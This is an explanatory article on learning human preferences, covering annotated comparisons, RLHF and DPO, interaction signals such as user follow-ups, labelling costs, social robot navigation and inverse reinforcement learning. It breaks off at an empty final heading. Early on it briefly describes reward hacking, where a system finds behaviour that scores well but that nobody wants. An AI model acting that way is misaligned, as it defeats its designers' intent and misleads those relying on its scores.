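# Learning human preferences from interaction instead of annotated data

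## Two sources of preference data: labels made for training and reactions during use

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their judgements or behaviour, because no programmer has managed to write the goal down. Chatbots, recommender systems, coding tools and robots that move among pedestrians all rely on some version of it. For conversational assistants, most of the evidence has come from annotation, meaning judgements or examples that people, usually paid, produce for training rather than while using the system for themselves. But people also give evidence of what they want when they use these systems, by correcting them, rephrasing requests, deleting suggestions, or taking over and finishing the job by hand.

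Writing a goal down as a formula is harder than it looks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward, so the robot needs a formula that turns its sensor readings into a number. A simple formula will only roughly match the intention, and the robot may then find behaviour that scores well but that nobody wants, a failure usually called reward hacking. A formula for a helpful answer would not even have sensor readings to start from. Lambert, in the textbook chapter *Preference Data*, calls it "effectively impossible" to capture complex human values in a single reward function.

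Engineers can write formulas for some of the simpler parts of good robot behaviour, such as passing people in a corridor. The formula in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) gives the robot a small penalty for every time step, rewards it for yielding when a pedestrian crosses its path, and penalises a collision more heavily if the robot had the chance to give way. Adjustable coefficients set how much speed the robot gives up for politeness. According to *Safe Gap-based Planning in Dynamic Settings* (2025), hand-engineered cost functions still dominate in industrial robots because they are reliable and easy to integrate. However, the coefficients are hard to choose, and the engineer may leave something out. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, point out that a handwritten reward may steer a robot around one pedestrian but fail to account for the lanes that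 form spontaneously in a crowd. A person walking in that crowd would immediately recognise that the robot was being rude, but would have trouble giving its rudeness a numerical score.

### The annotation route

Annotators only have to recognise the better of two answers. They don't need to define a good answer or be able to produce one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is built on this idea. Christiano and colleagues developed it on simulated robots and Atari games, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

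*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its own training method with a user who asks the model to answer with YES or NO whether water is wet. To collect labels for the same request, a developer starts with a model that has already learned from example answers written by annotators, and runs the request through it several times. The responses differ because the model picks its words partly at random. One might be "YES" and another "YES, water is wet." An annotator then ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their annotators between four and nine responses at a time, because a ranking contains a comparison for every pair, so four responses give six comparisons and nine give thirty-six.

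Next the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons. This second network, typically a language model with its last layer replaced, takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number that predicts how highly people would rate the response. Finally the developer trains the original model, called the policy because it is treated as a rule for choosing outputs. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, since the reward model's scores are reliable only for responses resembling those the annotators saw. No human takes part in this last stage, but the developer can then collect comparisons on the improved policy and repeat the process.

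One piece is missing from this description. Annotators supply choices, while the reward model outputs numbers, and something has to connect the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the score of response A. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predictions. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 means a 73% chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The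 penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. If the model scores "YES" one point above the full sentence and the annotator agrees, the penalty is 0.31. If the annotator preferred the sentence, the penalty is 1.31, and training changes the model's scores more.

In *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert describes the formula as a useful approximation, not a law of nature. Taken literally, it implies that annotators almost never make mistakes when one response scores much higher than the other. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this of people comparing short video clips, so they assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. The formula also places all responses on a single scale. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.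 In *Lecture 8*, Lambert adds that preferences change during labelling and depend on how the question is framed, and that a single score has to reflect tone, length, honesty and many other qualities.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, arrives at a similar result without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the training goal of RLHF, which is high reward with a penalty for drift, and used the fact that the best possible policy for that goal has a known form. Turned around, the form expresses the reward of a response through the policy itself:

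reward = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model) + a term shared by all responses to the same prompt

The constant β sets the strength of the drift penalty. The term shared by both responses cancels because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, and the remaining terms are substituted into the formula above. Training then needs only pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Each update makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, with the largest effect on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training as advantages.

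### The same event as an interaction signal

Suppose a real user gets the answer "YES, water is wet." and writes back: "I said YES or NO only." This reply is an interaction signal, which is anything a person does while using a system that gives evidence about what they want. Kleine Buening and colleagues represent such data as triples of the conversation so far, the model's response, and the user's next message (the follow-up). A conversation in which the user replies to five responses yields five triples with overlapping histories. If the user closes the window instead of replying, there is no follow-up to learn from, whether they were satisfied or not.

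An annotator looking at the same response would fill in a form. Ouyang and colleagues asked theirs to rate overall quality from 1 to 7, then answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response failed to follow the instruction, met a constraint in the prompt, or contained invented facts or harmful advice. The water sentence would fail on the constraint and pass on most of the rest. It might score a 4 or a 5 overall, since it contains the answer and the extra words do little harm. In a comparison it would presumably rank below a bare "YES". Because every response gets the same questions, the records are orderly and a developer can compare thousands of them. But they also involve guesswork, since Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to infer what the user had meant, and acknowledged that people who did not write a prompt may misread it. Here, an annotator could reasonably find the longer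 answer friendlier.

The follow-up removes that doubt, because this user minded enough to type a complaint. The complaint also shows where the fault is, since the user objects only to the words after YES. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes feedback that evaluates from feedback that instructs, and the six-word complaint does both.

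However, the user gave no score and saw no rival response, so neither a Bradley-Terry reward model nor DPO can use the complaint as it stands. A person or program must first supply a better answer to pair with the original. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method related to DPO, can learn from single responses marked good or bad, but reducing the complaint to a bad mark discards the part about the extra words. The user also had no reason to comment on matters that an annotator's form would cover, such as whether the answer is true. Unlike annotators, who judge whatever the developer gives them, users choose whether to give feedback. Metz and colleagues caution that an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down tends to indicate a very good or very bad response, so the developer must decide how to interpret a lack of feedback.

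Both sources can produce data in the same format. ChatGPT has shown users two responses side by side and asked them to choose one, and the image generator Midjourney offers several pictures and, by Lambert's account, trains on the one the user selects. Annotators make the same kind of comparison, but these choices count as interaction signals because people make them during their own work. Mixtures of the two sources are also common. Most of the prompts behind InstructGPT came from OpenAI's customers, while about 40 contractors supplied the judgements.

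### Explicit or implicit, fresh or logged, personal or general

Explicit feedback is a reaction that a person gives as an evaluation, such as a thumbs-down or "that is wrong". Implicit feedback is behaviour that has some other purpose but from which an observer can infer an evaluation. "I said YES or NO only" is explicit. If the user had instead asked the question again with "one word" at the end, or deleted "water is wet" before pasting the answer into a form, the feedback would have been implicit. It would also have been more ambiguous, because someone who retypes a question may be unhappy with the answer or may have noticed a flaw in their own wording.

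Researchers define "implicit" and "explicit" differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Kleine Buening and colleagues call follow-ups like this one implicit because they arrive without a rating or label. Metz and colleagues also class natural language as implicit, because a program must interpret a sentence before it becomes a reward, while a button press needs no interpretation. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts corrections and clarifications as explicit and reserves "implicit" for cues such as frustration or disengagement. Dividing signals by the person's purpose seems best for studying what people meant to tell the system. An engineer who wants to know how much guesswork a signal requires may prefer Metz and colleagues' division.

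It also matters which model the user was reacting to. On-policy data comes from the version of the model that the developer is training. In reinforcement learning, this strictly means that every update uses outputs from the newest version. Lambert notes that people who collect preference data use the term more loosely, for outputs from the current family of models. In logged data, a different model often wrote the responses. If the water sentence came from an old model and the new one already answers "YES", the complaint still shows what the user wanted, but it corrects a mistake that the new model does not make, and the log contains none of the mistakes that the new model does make. Correcting for this mismatch statistically would require the probabilities that the old model gave to each word it wrote, which the public conversation logs used by Kleine Buening and colleagues do not include.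 A log can still be on-policy in the looser sense if it is recent, such as last night's log from the version still in training.

The complaint also doesn't show whether the preference is general or personal. Perhaps people who ask for YES or NO want exactly that, in which case the developer should train the model to do it for all users. Or perhaps this user likes curt answers and the next one would have welcomed the sentence. In the notation of the reward model, a general preference is a score r(prompt, response) that all users share, while a personal one is r(prompt, response, person). Standard annotation aims at the shared score, but Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

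For the personal version, Jin and colleagues use a language model to summarise a user's past conversations into a short persona, which the reward model reads along with the request. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) describes a system that maintains hypotheses about each user and refines them during the conversation. A single follow-up is not enough to tell whether a preference is general or personal. The same complaint from ten users about the same sort of request probably reflects a general rule, while ten such complaints from one user, about requests that never mentioned length, probably reflect that user's taste.

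### Training signals that need no human reaction

A developer can also get preference labels without having a person judge the responses. With AI feedback, a language model produces the labels instead of an annotator, often by following a written rubric. For some tasks, code can check the response automatically. One line can test whether a response is exactly "YES" or "NO", and so mark the water sentence as a failure at almost no cost. Lambert gives similar cases, such as preferring a correct solution in mathematics to an incorrect one, or rewarding a program that passes its tests. Such checks can establish that the model broke the instruction, but not whether the user cared.

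The corridor is a harder case because only parts of good conduct there are measurable. Chen and colleagues use rules to compare two recorded stretches of robot movement. A stretch without a collision beats one with a collision. If both or neither had a collision, the one with more progress towards the goal wins. How often the robot came too close to someone can change the confidence of the progress comparison but never reverse it. A reward model then learns from these labels as it would from an annotator's. This saves annotators' time, and the engineer doesn't have to write the reward itself. But an engineer still wrote the rules, which rank the robot's progress above pedestrians' comfort, and the pedestrians might have chosen a different order.

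## What labelled preference data costs and how the bill can be cut

The first developers of conversational assistants had to pay people to judge the parts of good behaviour that no rule or automatic check covers, because few people were using their models as assistants yet. When OpenAI began work on InstructGPT, customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so Ouyang and colleagues paid labelers to make up requests as well as answer them. Later they could use real customers' prompts, but most of those customers came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI's own employees.

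The reactions of such early users would have been hard to use anyway. A program has to interpret a complaint before it can learn from it, and developers were buying labels to build models that could do that. Robots still have a further difficulty, because a robot that learns how to behave in corridors from pedestrians' reactions has to get in their way first. Having many users also doesn't mean that a developer will train on their data. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, yet *Llama 2* (2023) states that the example answers used to train its chatbot include no Meta user data.

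### Labels and workers behind three assistants

OpenAI hired its roughly 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked responses to about 33,000. The rankings yielded between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairwise comparisons, depending on how many responses each included. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, though, and the reward model overfitted when Ouyang and colleagues treated them as separate data. The last stage of training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3. Labelers preferred a small InstructGPT model's answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

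Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a looser arrangement at Anthropic. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two responses at every turn, which gave about four comparisons per conversation. They asked for assistance and picked the better response for the helpfulness data, but tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response for the harmlessness data. Conversations with the first models yielded 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. A second round, in which a preference model picked promising answers from a larger batch, added 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. A final 22,000 helpfulness comparisons came from models the team retrained roughly once a week for five weeks.

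That makes 162,000 comparisons, and a small group produced most of them. Early in the project, about 20 people produced about 80% of the data. Later, around 30 selected workers did the priority tasks, while a wider group from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, mostly tried to provoke the model.

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches. An annotator wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two variants of the model, and marked the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better or a near-tie. Meta stopped buying example answers at 27,540 because the model's answers were often as good as the annotators', and moved the effort to comparisons. The reward model was still improving with more data when collection ended, so there was still a case for buying more comparisons.

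### Driving a robot politely, for the record

For a robot, the equivalent of an annotator's example answer is a recording of a person steering it through a crowd, which a learning algorithm tries to copy. Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, collected such demonstrations on the campus of the University of Texas at Austin. Four people, two of them authors, walked about two metres behind a four-legged Spot or a wheeled Jackal and steered it by joystick. They went out at busy hours, including on two football game days, and recorded 138 trajectories covering 25 miles and 8.7 hours.

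This is tiny compared with chatbot datasets but large for the field. The earlier JRDB dataset has 64 minutes of driving, and another, THÖR, has an hour in a single laboratory room with a robot that did not react to the people around it. Recorded hours also understate the labour, since each one needs a driver, a working robot and a real crowd. Rare situations also yield few examples. The team tagged 74 cases of moving with the flow of pedestrians, but only six blind corners and six stationary queues.

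Karnan and colleagues used the demonstrations to train a network to imitate the drivers, then had 14 people encounter the Spot under this network and under move_base, a planner that does not account for social norms. On a five-point scale, participants rated the network 4.39 for consideration and 4.71 for safety, against 2.86 and 2.89 for the planner. The test was easy, though, because it involved one person who either stood in the robot's path or walked towards it. In *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, Karnan (2024) went on to combine a classical planner with imitation, and participants generally preferred the combination to either alone. If that holds more widely, engineers may not need demonstrations for the stretches that a planner already handles acceptably.

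SCAND's four drivers, all in one city, also have their own habits. A classifier given ten seconds of recording from the same road could tell two of them apart 74% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A robot that copies these drivers will keep to the right, as people do in Austin. SCAND doesn't record rewards, so it shows what the driver did but provides no score for that action or the alternatives. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) concludes that no existing dataset fully supports reinforcement learning of social navigation from start to finish.

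### Prices in 2026

Conversational labelling began as work for generalists, but laboratories now also pay people who can judge whether a legal argument or a physics derivation is sound. Recruiters advertise rates of up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

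Mercor, a start-up that supplies such specialists to AI companies, says it pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) puts their number at 30,000. That averages about $133 per contractor per day, which an attorney on the top rate would earn in 20 minutes, so most of the contractors must work short days or earn much less than the headline rates. Over a year, the payments would come to nearly $1.5 billion. AI companies presumably pay more than this, since they also have to cover Mercor's own costs and profit, but only some of the money pays for comparisons.

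According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a small contract for preference data costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Buyers will probably throw out much of the early batches while they and the vendor settle the instructions. They have to book high-demand subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and some vendors have delivered what they promised only under threat of legal action.

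Suppose a developer wants 100,000 comparisons, has three workers judge each one, and allows five minutes per judgement. The labelling would take 25,000 hours.

| Hourly rate | One worker per comparison (8,333 hours) | Three workers per comparison (25,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| $30 (illustrative generalist) | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| $120 (software engineer) | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
| $170 (physicist) | $1.4 million | $4.25 million |
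| $400 (attorney) | $3.3 million | $10 million |

If three workers each spend five minutes on a comparison, it costs $7.50 at the lowest hourly rate and $100 at the highest. Comparing two short chat replies should take less time than that and checking a contract far more, so the real cost gap between generalist and specialist work is probably wider. At five minutes per comparison, with one worker paid $30 an hour, a dataset the size of Llama 2's would cost about $3.5 million.

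### Disagreement, staleness and other costs outside the invoice

The table has a column for three workers because annotators disagree. OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If every comparison has a right answer, and all workers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, then two workers who are each right with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to 0.73 gives p ≈ 0.84. A majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 0.93, so tripling the bill cuts the error rate from 16% to 7%. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons to save money.

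The assumption that each comparison has a right answer is doubtful, however. Where people want different things, a majority vote overrules the minority, and a single label hides the disagreement. Other comparisons are near-ties, with hardly any right answer to find. Meta's safety reward model matched annotators' choices 94% of the time on safety pairs where they had rated one response significantly better, but only 55% of the time on near-ties.

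Checking the quality of crowdworkers' labels is hard. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers on about 320 examples, though they suspected the sample was unrepresentative. They tried having workers review each other's conversations, but workers who brought up difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so the measure would have penalised some of the most useful contributors. The researchers instead read samples of the workers' writing. Although they had told workers that "lying isn't helpful", workers still often preferred answers with web links that led nowhere.

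Paid labels may also reflect who the labelers are and what instructions they receive. OpenAI's labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time, so replacing some labelers with others made little difference. But all these labelers worked from OpenAI's instructions, which also influenced the results. Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. For example, when asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

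Comparisons also become less useful as training moves the policy away from the kinds of answers that annotators saw. Meta therefore gathered new comparisons on the latest Llama 2 before each new round of tuning. Llama 3 went through six rounds, each with newly bought preferences (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Meta still used the old labels to train the reward model, but used only the latest batches for DPO. A developer who stops buying after the first round thus has a reward model that fits the old policy's answers better than the new one's. Lambert estimates that millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model.

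Working conditions affect the workers and, through them, the data. Anthropic tried to pay well above California's minimum wage, and warned workers who provoked the model that they might see upsetting material. Workers on Upwork could earn by the hour, but those on Mechanical Turk were paid by the task, so a slow model reduced their earnings until they complained and Anthropic raised the rate. Payment by task also encouraged quick conversations. Anthropic selected similar numbers of workers from the two platforms, but those on Mechanical Turk produced 80–85% of the comparisons in a typical week. The best-paid work pays more in 2026, but Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes even work at $150 an hour or more as precarious, and even elite workers as expendable. Many of those who take it are laid-off professionals, underemployed writers or recent graduates with advanced degrees and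 poor job prospects.

### Choosing which questions to ask

Some comparisons provide a reward model with more information than others. If the model gives response A a 90% chance of beating B, the annotator's choice supplies 0.47 bits of information on average, compared with a full bit if the model gives A an even chance. These figures are the entropy of the prediction, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that A wins. Active preference learning therefore asks people about the pairs on which the current model is least certain.

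*Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Wang, Wang and Min, 2022) applied the idea to a robot crossing a space full of pedestrians. The method, FAPL, first gathers varied behaviour for raters to compare. The authors steered a simulated robot to its goal 500 times with a keyboard, and the robot also explored on its own, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. A program cut the recordings into segments of about 15 seconds and selected uncertain pairs. Ten raters, all students or professionals in robotics, then gave 1,500 judgements on whether the first segment was better, the second was better, or the two were equal. The robot learned from a reward model fitted to these judgements.

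Watching 1,500 such pairs takes about 12.5 hours, or $375 at $30 an hour, plus the authors' time at the keyboard. In simulations with 15 pedestrians, the robot trained on these pairs spent 4.8% of its time within 0.3 metres of someone. The lowest figure among the competing robots with a handwritten reward was 25.1%.

Wang and colleagues then recruited ten participants to walk around a physical robot under three different controllers. Those who came close to the robot found its behaviour most comfortable and natural under FAPL, and one liked that it turned early to leave space. Those who kept their distance gave all three controllers middling scores for comfort. The participants were eight men and two women with an average age of 22, so the test is weak evidence of how an elderly person would feel about the robot.

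The experiment also doesn't show how much labelling FAPL saved by choosing its questions. Wang and colleagues compared FAPL with a version that also received 1,500 judgements but had no demonstrations or exploration phase. That version spent 6.1% of its time too close to people, so the demonstrations and exploration made the judgements somewhat more effective. To measure the saving from question selection, they would have needed a version that asked about random pairs.

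Selecting pairs purely by uncertainty can waste labels when training conversational assistants. A reward model can be uncertain because it has too little data, in which case a label helps, or because the two answers are equally good, in which case the label is close to a coin toss. Entropy is high in both cases, so a developer may spend a specialist's time on the near-ties that Meta's reward models could barely predict after more than a million comparisons.

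### Letting a model do the labelling

AI feedback removes the hourly rate for comparisons that a model makes instead of a person. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers still had people compare answers for helpfulness, but used a language model to compare them for harmlessness, guided by a short list of principles written by people. In the earlier data from Bai and colleagues, harmlessness accounts for 44,000 of the 162,000 comparisons, so the same division there would have saved about 27% of the human judgements. It would also have spared workers the job of picking the more harmful of two replies.

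Other developers let models do nearly all the labelling. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists Open-Hermes-Preferences, a public dataset of roughly a million AI-generated preferences. OpenAI's human-labelled WebGPT dataset has 20,000. Lambert observes that many new teams skip human preference data entirely because collecting it is so much trouble, and that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows what mix of human and AI labels those laboratories use for their latest models.

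Meta's tests give a rough idea of what human labels added in 2023. Meta asked GPT-4, which had not been trained on its data, to choose the better of two answers. GPT-4 matched the annotators on 58.6% of helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of safety pairs, while Meta's own reward models for helpfulness and safety reached 63.2% and 64.5%. All four figures look low because the test sets contain many near-ties. Training on more than a million human comparisons gave Meta's models an advantage of about five or six percentage points over a judge model with no special training, and today's judge models are much stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023. However, a judge model that agrees with annotators also misses what they miss, and it probably learned some of its preferences from comparisons that someone paid for earlier. Some methods that train on users' conversations also depend on such earlier labels.

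In hybrid routing, a judge model labels most items and the developer sends only the rest to people. If 20,000 of the 100,000 comparisons in the budget above went to three workers each, the labour would cost $150,000 at $30 an hour instead of $750,000. Choosing the 20,000 is difficult. Routing by the judge's confidence sends people mostly uncertain cases and misses those where the judge is confident and wrong. Bai and colleagues found some of these errors in their own preference models. One model rated a polished but subtly false account of US presidential elections much higher than an admission of ignorance that suggested a web search. A sensible routing rule would therefore also send people a random sample of the items the judge labelled with high confidence, which uses up part of the saving.

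### Asking users to compare two answers

Users can make comparisons too, and they know what they wanted from their own question. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where visitors put a prompt to two models and vote for the better answer. Between April 2023 and January 2024, the site gathered around 240,000 votes from over 90,000 people, about 50% more than Anthropic's 162,000 comparisons. At five minutes each and $30 an hour, that many judgements would have cost $600,000. The organisers also reduced the number of votes they needed by pairing models of similar strength more often, since it is hardest to tell which of those is better. They used the votes to rank models, but a developer could train on data in the same format.

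Part of what a company buys from an annotator is the right to check the work. It can slip questions with known answers into an annotator's queue, but a user brings their own questions and may click on either answer just to get on with things. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to spot careless users without checking any individual answer. The company draws the two responses from models of unequal strength and watches how often each user picks the stronger one:

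P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often careful people prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for choosing at random to 1 for full care. If μ is 0.74, a fully careful user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, a half-attentive user 62%, and a user choosing at random 50%. An algorithm estimates each user's η from their past choices, and the company discards the labels from the least attentive users. The company pays only for labels on a few tens of examples, which engineers or language experts judge to measure μ.

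Cai and Li tested this with 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each, and trained a model with DPO on those choices. Keeping the most attentive 80% of users raised the trained model's win rate over the original by between one and six percentage points, depending on the prompts and the mix of users. With two copies of the same model, the filter made no difference, as the formula predicts. But a reward model made the careful choices and a random number generator made the careless ones, so the users were careless in exactly the way the method assumes.

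The filter could misclassify real users in both directions. Someone who always picks the longer answer will look attentive if the stronger model writes longer answers. Someone who prefers the weaker model's plain style will look careless, and the company will throw away a real preference. The method also needs a long record of each user's choices. Over 50 choices, the gap between 74% and 50% is more than three standard errors, but Chatbot Arena's visitors cast fewer than three votes each on average, which is far too few to judge anyone by. Some of the work also moves to the users, who read two answers instead of one, including one from a model that the company knows is worse.

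## Theory: what behaviour can and cannot reveal about preferences

Most reactions show a preference less directly than a vote between two answers. Someone who pushes a robot aside or retypes a question hasn't said what they would have preferred, so a program that learns from such reactions has to infer what the person wanted from what they did.

Inverse reinforcement learning, set out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), is the classic attempt to infer preferences from behaviour. It starts with a person's behaviour instead of a reward, assumes that the behaviour is good at collecting some unknown reward, and tries to find that reward.

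A simpler program would just copy the person, but copying works badly in places the person never went. The robot that learned from four drivers in Austin to keep right would presumably keep right even in a city where people keep left. If it had learned that the purpose is to stay out of the way of oncoming people, it could change sides. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) adds that a machine needs to know the reward to outperform the person it learned from.

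### Many goals fit the same behaviour

A reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits whatever the person did. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and addressed it by preferring rewards under which the observed behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives. But less trivial rewards can also be impossible to tell apart. Suppose a delivery robot, on top of its usual reward, gains a point for every metre it moves closer to its destination and loses one for every metre it moves away. All routes between the same two places earn the same total, so the points don't affect which route is best, and an observer couldn't tell whether the robot was receiving them.

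In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. Demonstrations by a perfect expert leave more candidates than almost any other source. Comparisons leave fewer, and can reveal more if annotators sometimes make mistakes. An annotator who never errs shows only which response is better. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula, their error rate also shows how much better it is, because they make fewer errors when the gap is wider. However, this requires errors that match the formula exactly and many judgements of each pair, and OpenAI mostly paid for one judgement per pair.

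The remaining ambiguity often does no harm in the setting where the machine learned, because the candidate rewards mostly lead to the same behaviour there, but it matters when the setting changes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an estimate that always fits the observed behaviour perfectly, which sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Suppose an office worker takes the long corridor nine days out of ten because there is a coffee machine at the end. The estimate is −0.11 for the long corridor and −2.3 for the short one, as if the worker liked the corridor itself. If someone moves the coffee machine, the worker will change routes, but the estimate will still predict the long corridor. An experimenter could discover the error by moving the coffee machine, and the paper suggests that experiments in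 changed environments may identify the true reward, though a developer with only a log of past behaviour can't run them.

### Every reaction as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a common way to read very different reactions. They treat each one as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed the options for the person. A second ingredient, which they call grounding, translates each option into something the robot could do, because a reward applies to robot behaviour and not to a shove or a sentence. The person then chooses with this probability:

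P(choice) = exp(β × r(choice)) / sum of exp(β × r(option)) over all options

Here r is the reward of the robot behaviour that an option stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. (This β is unrelated to the β in DPO.) At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

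A comparison fits directly, since the options are the two behaviours shown. A correction is harder to fit. Suppose a person pushes a robot arm ten centimetres to the left while it is carrying a cup. The options are all the pushes they could have given at that moment. Each push stands for a complete path, which the program finds by bending the planned path smoothly through the new position while keeping its start and end fixed. By choosing this push, the person indicates that its path is probably better than those of harder, softer or differently aimed pushes. A simpler version compares only the corrected path with the original.

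A person who switches a robot off implicitly chooses that over leaving it alone. Switching it off represents the path so far followed by standing still, while leaving it alone represents the path the robot was about to complete. The robot can therefore treat the switch-off as a preference for the first path over the second, and learn to avoid what it was about to do.

The same reasoning helps interpret language. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also need interpretation. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a machine relative to what they expected of it. The researchers therefore treat a punishment as a choice of the expected behaviour over the actual one. On this reading, a user who expects a lot may give a thumbs-down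 to a response that would have pleased someone else.

If the reactions are independent given the reward, a program can multiply their probabilities and learn from all of them together. The approach therefore appeals most to anyone with a mixture of edits, complaints and interruptions. The main danger is that the program has a wrong list of the options users had. If it assumes that users could have edited an answer, but they never found the edit button, it will treat the lack of edits as evidence of satisfaction. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may learn a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

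### A robot passes in a corridor

Suppose a robot is passing close to someone who values either distance or speed. A person who values speed would rather the robot hurried through than made a detour. The robot initially assigns each possibility a probability of 0.5. The person can push the robot away or do nothing. For someone who values distance, pushing has a reward of 1 and doing nothing has a reward of 0. For someone who values speed, these rewards are reversed. If β is 2, a person who values distance pushes with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88, and a person who values speed pushes with probability of about 0.12.

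If the person pushes, Bayes' rule gives:

P(distance after a push) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

If the person was watching and did nothing, the same calculation gives 0.12. Silence is then as informative as a push.

Now suppose there was a 50% chance that the person was looking at their phone and didn't notice the robot. Someone who isn't watching always stays silent, so:

P(silence if they value distance) = 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.56

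P(silence if they value speed) = 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.94

P(distance after silence) = 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.94) = 0.37

A push still raises the probability of "distance" to 0.88, because only someone who noticed the robot can push it. Silence is now much weaker evidence. If the person's attention varies independently from one pass to the next, it takes four silent passes to cancel one push. If the person is either watching the whole time or not at all, a probability that starts at 0.5 never falls below 0.36, however many silent passes there are. In this model even people who value speed occasionally push by mistake, so a very long silence is mostly evidence that the person isn't watching.

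A developer who counts every chatbot answer that draws no comment as a success is using the 0.12, when something like the 0.37 may be closer. The other numbers are also assumptions, including β, which the robot can't determine from one push. A push raises the probability to only 0.62 if β is 0.5 instead of 2, and to 0.99 if β is 5.

### Teaching on purpose, and asking

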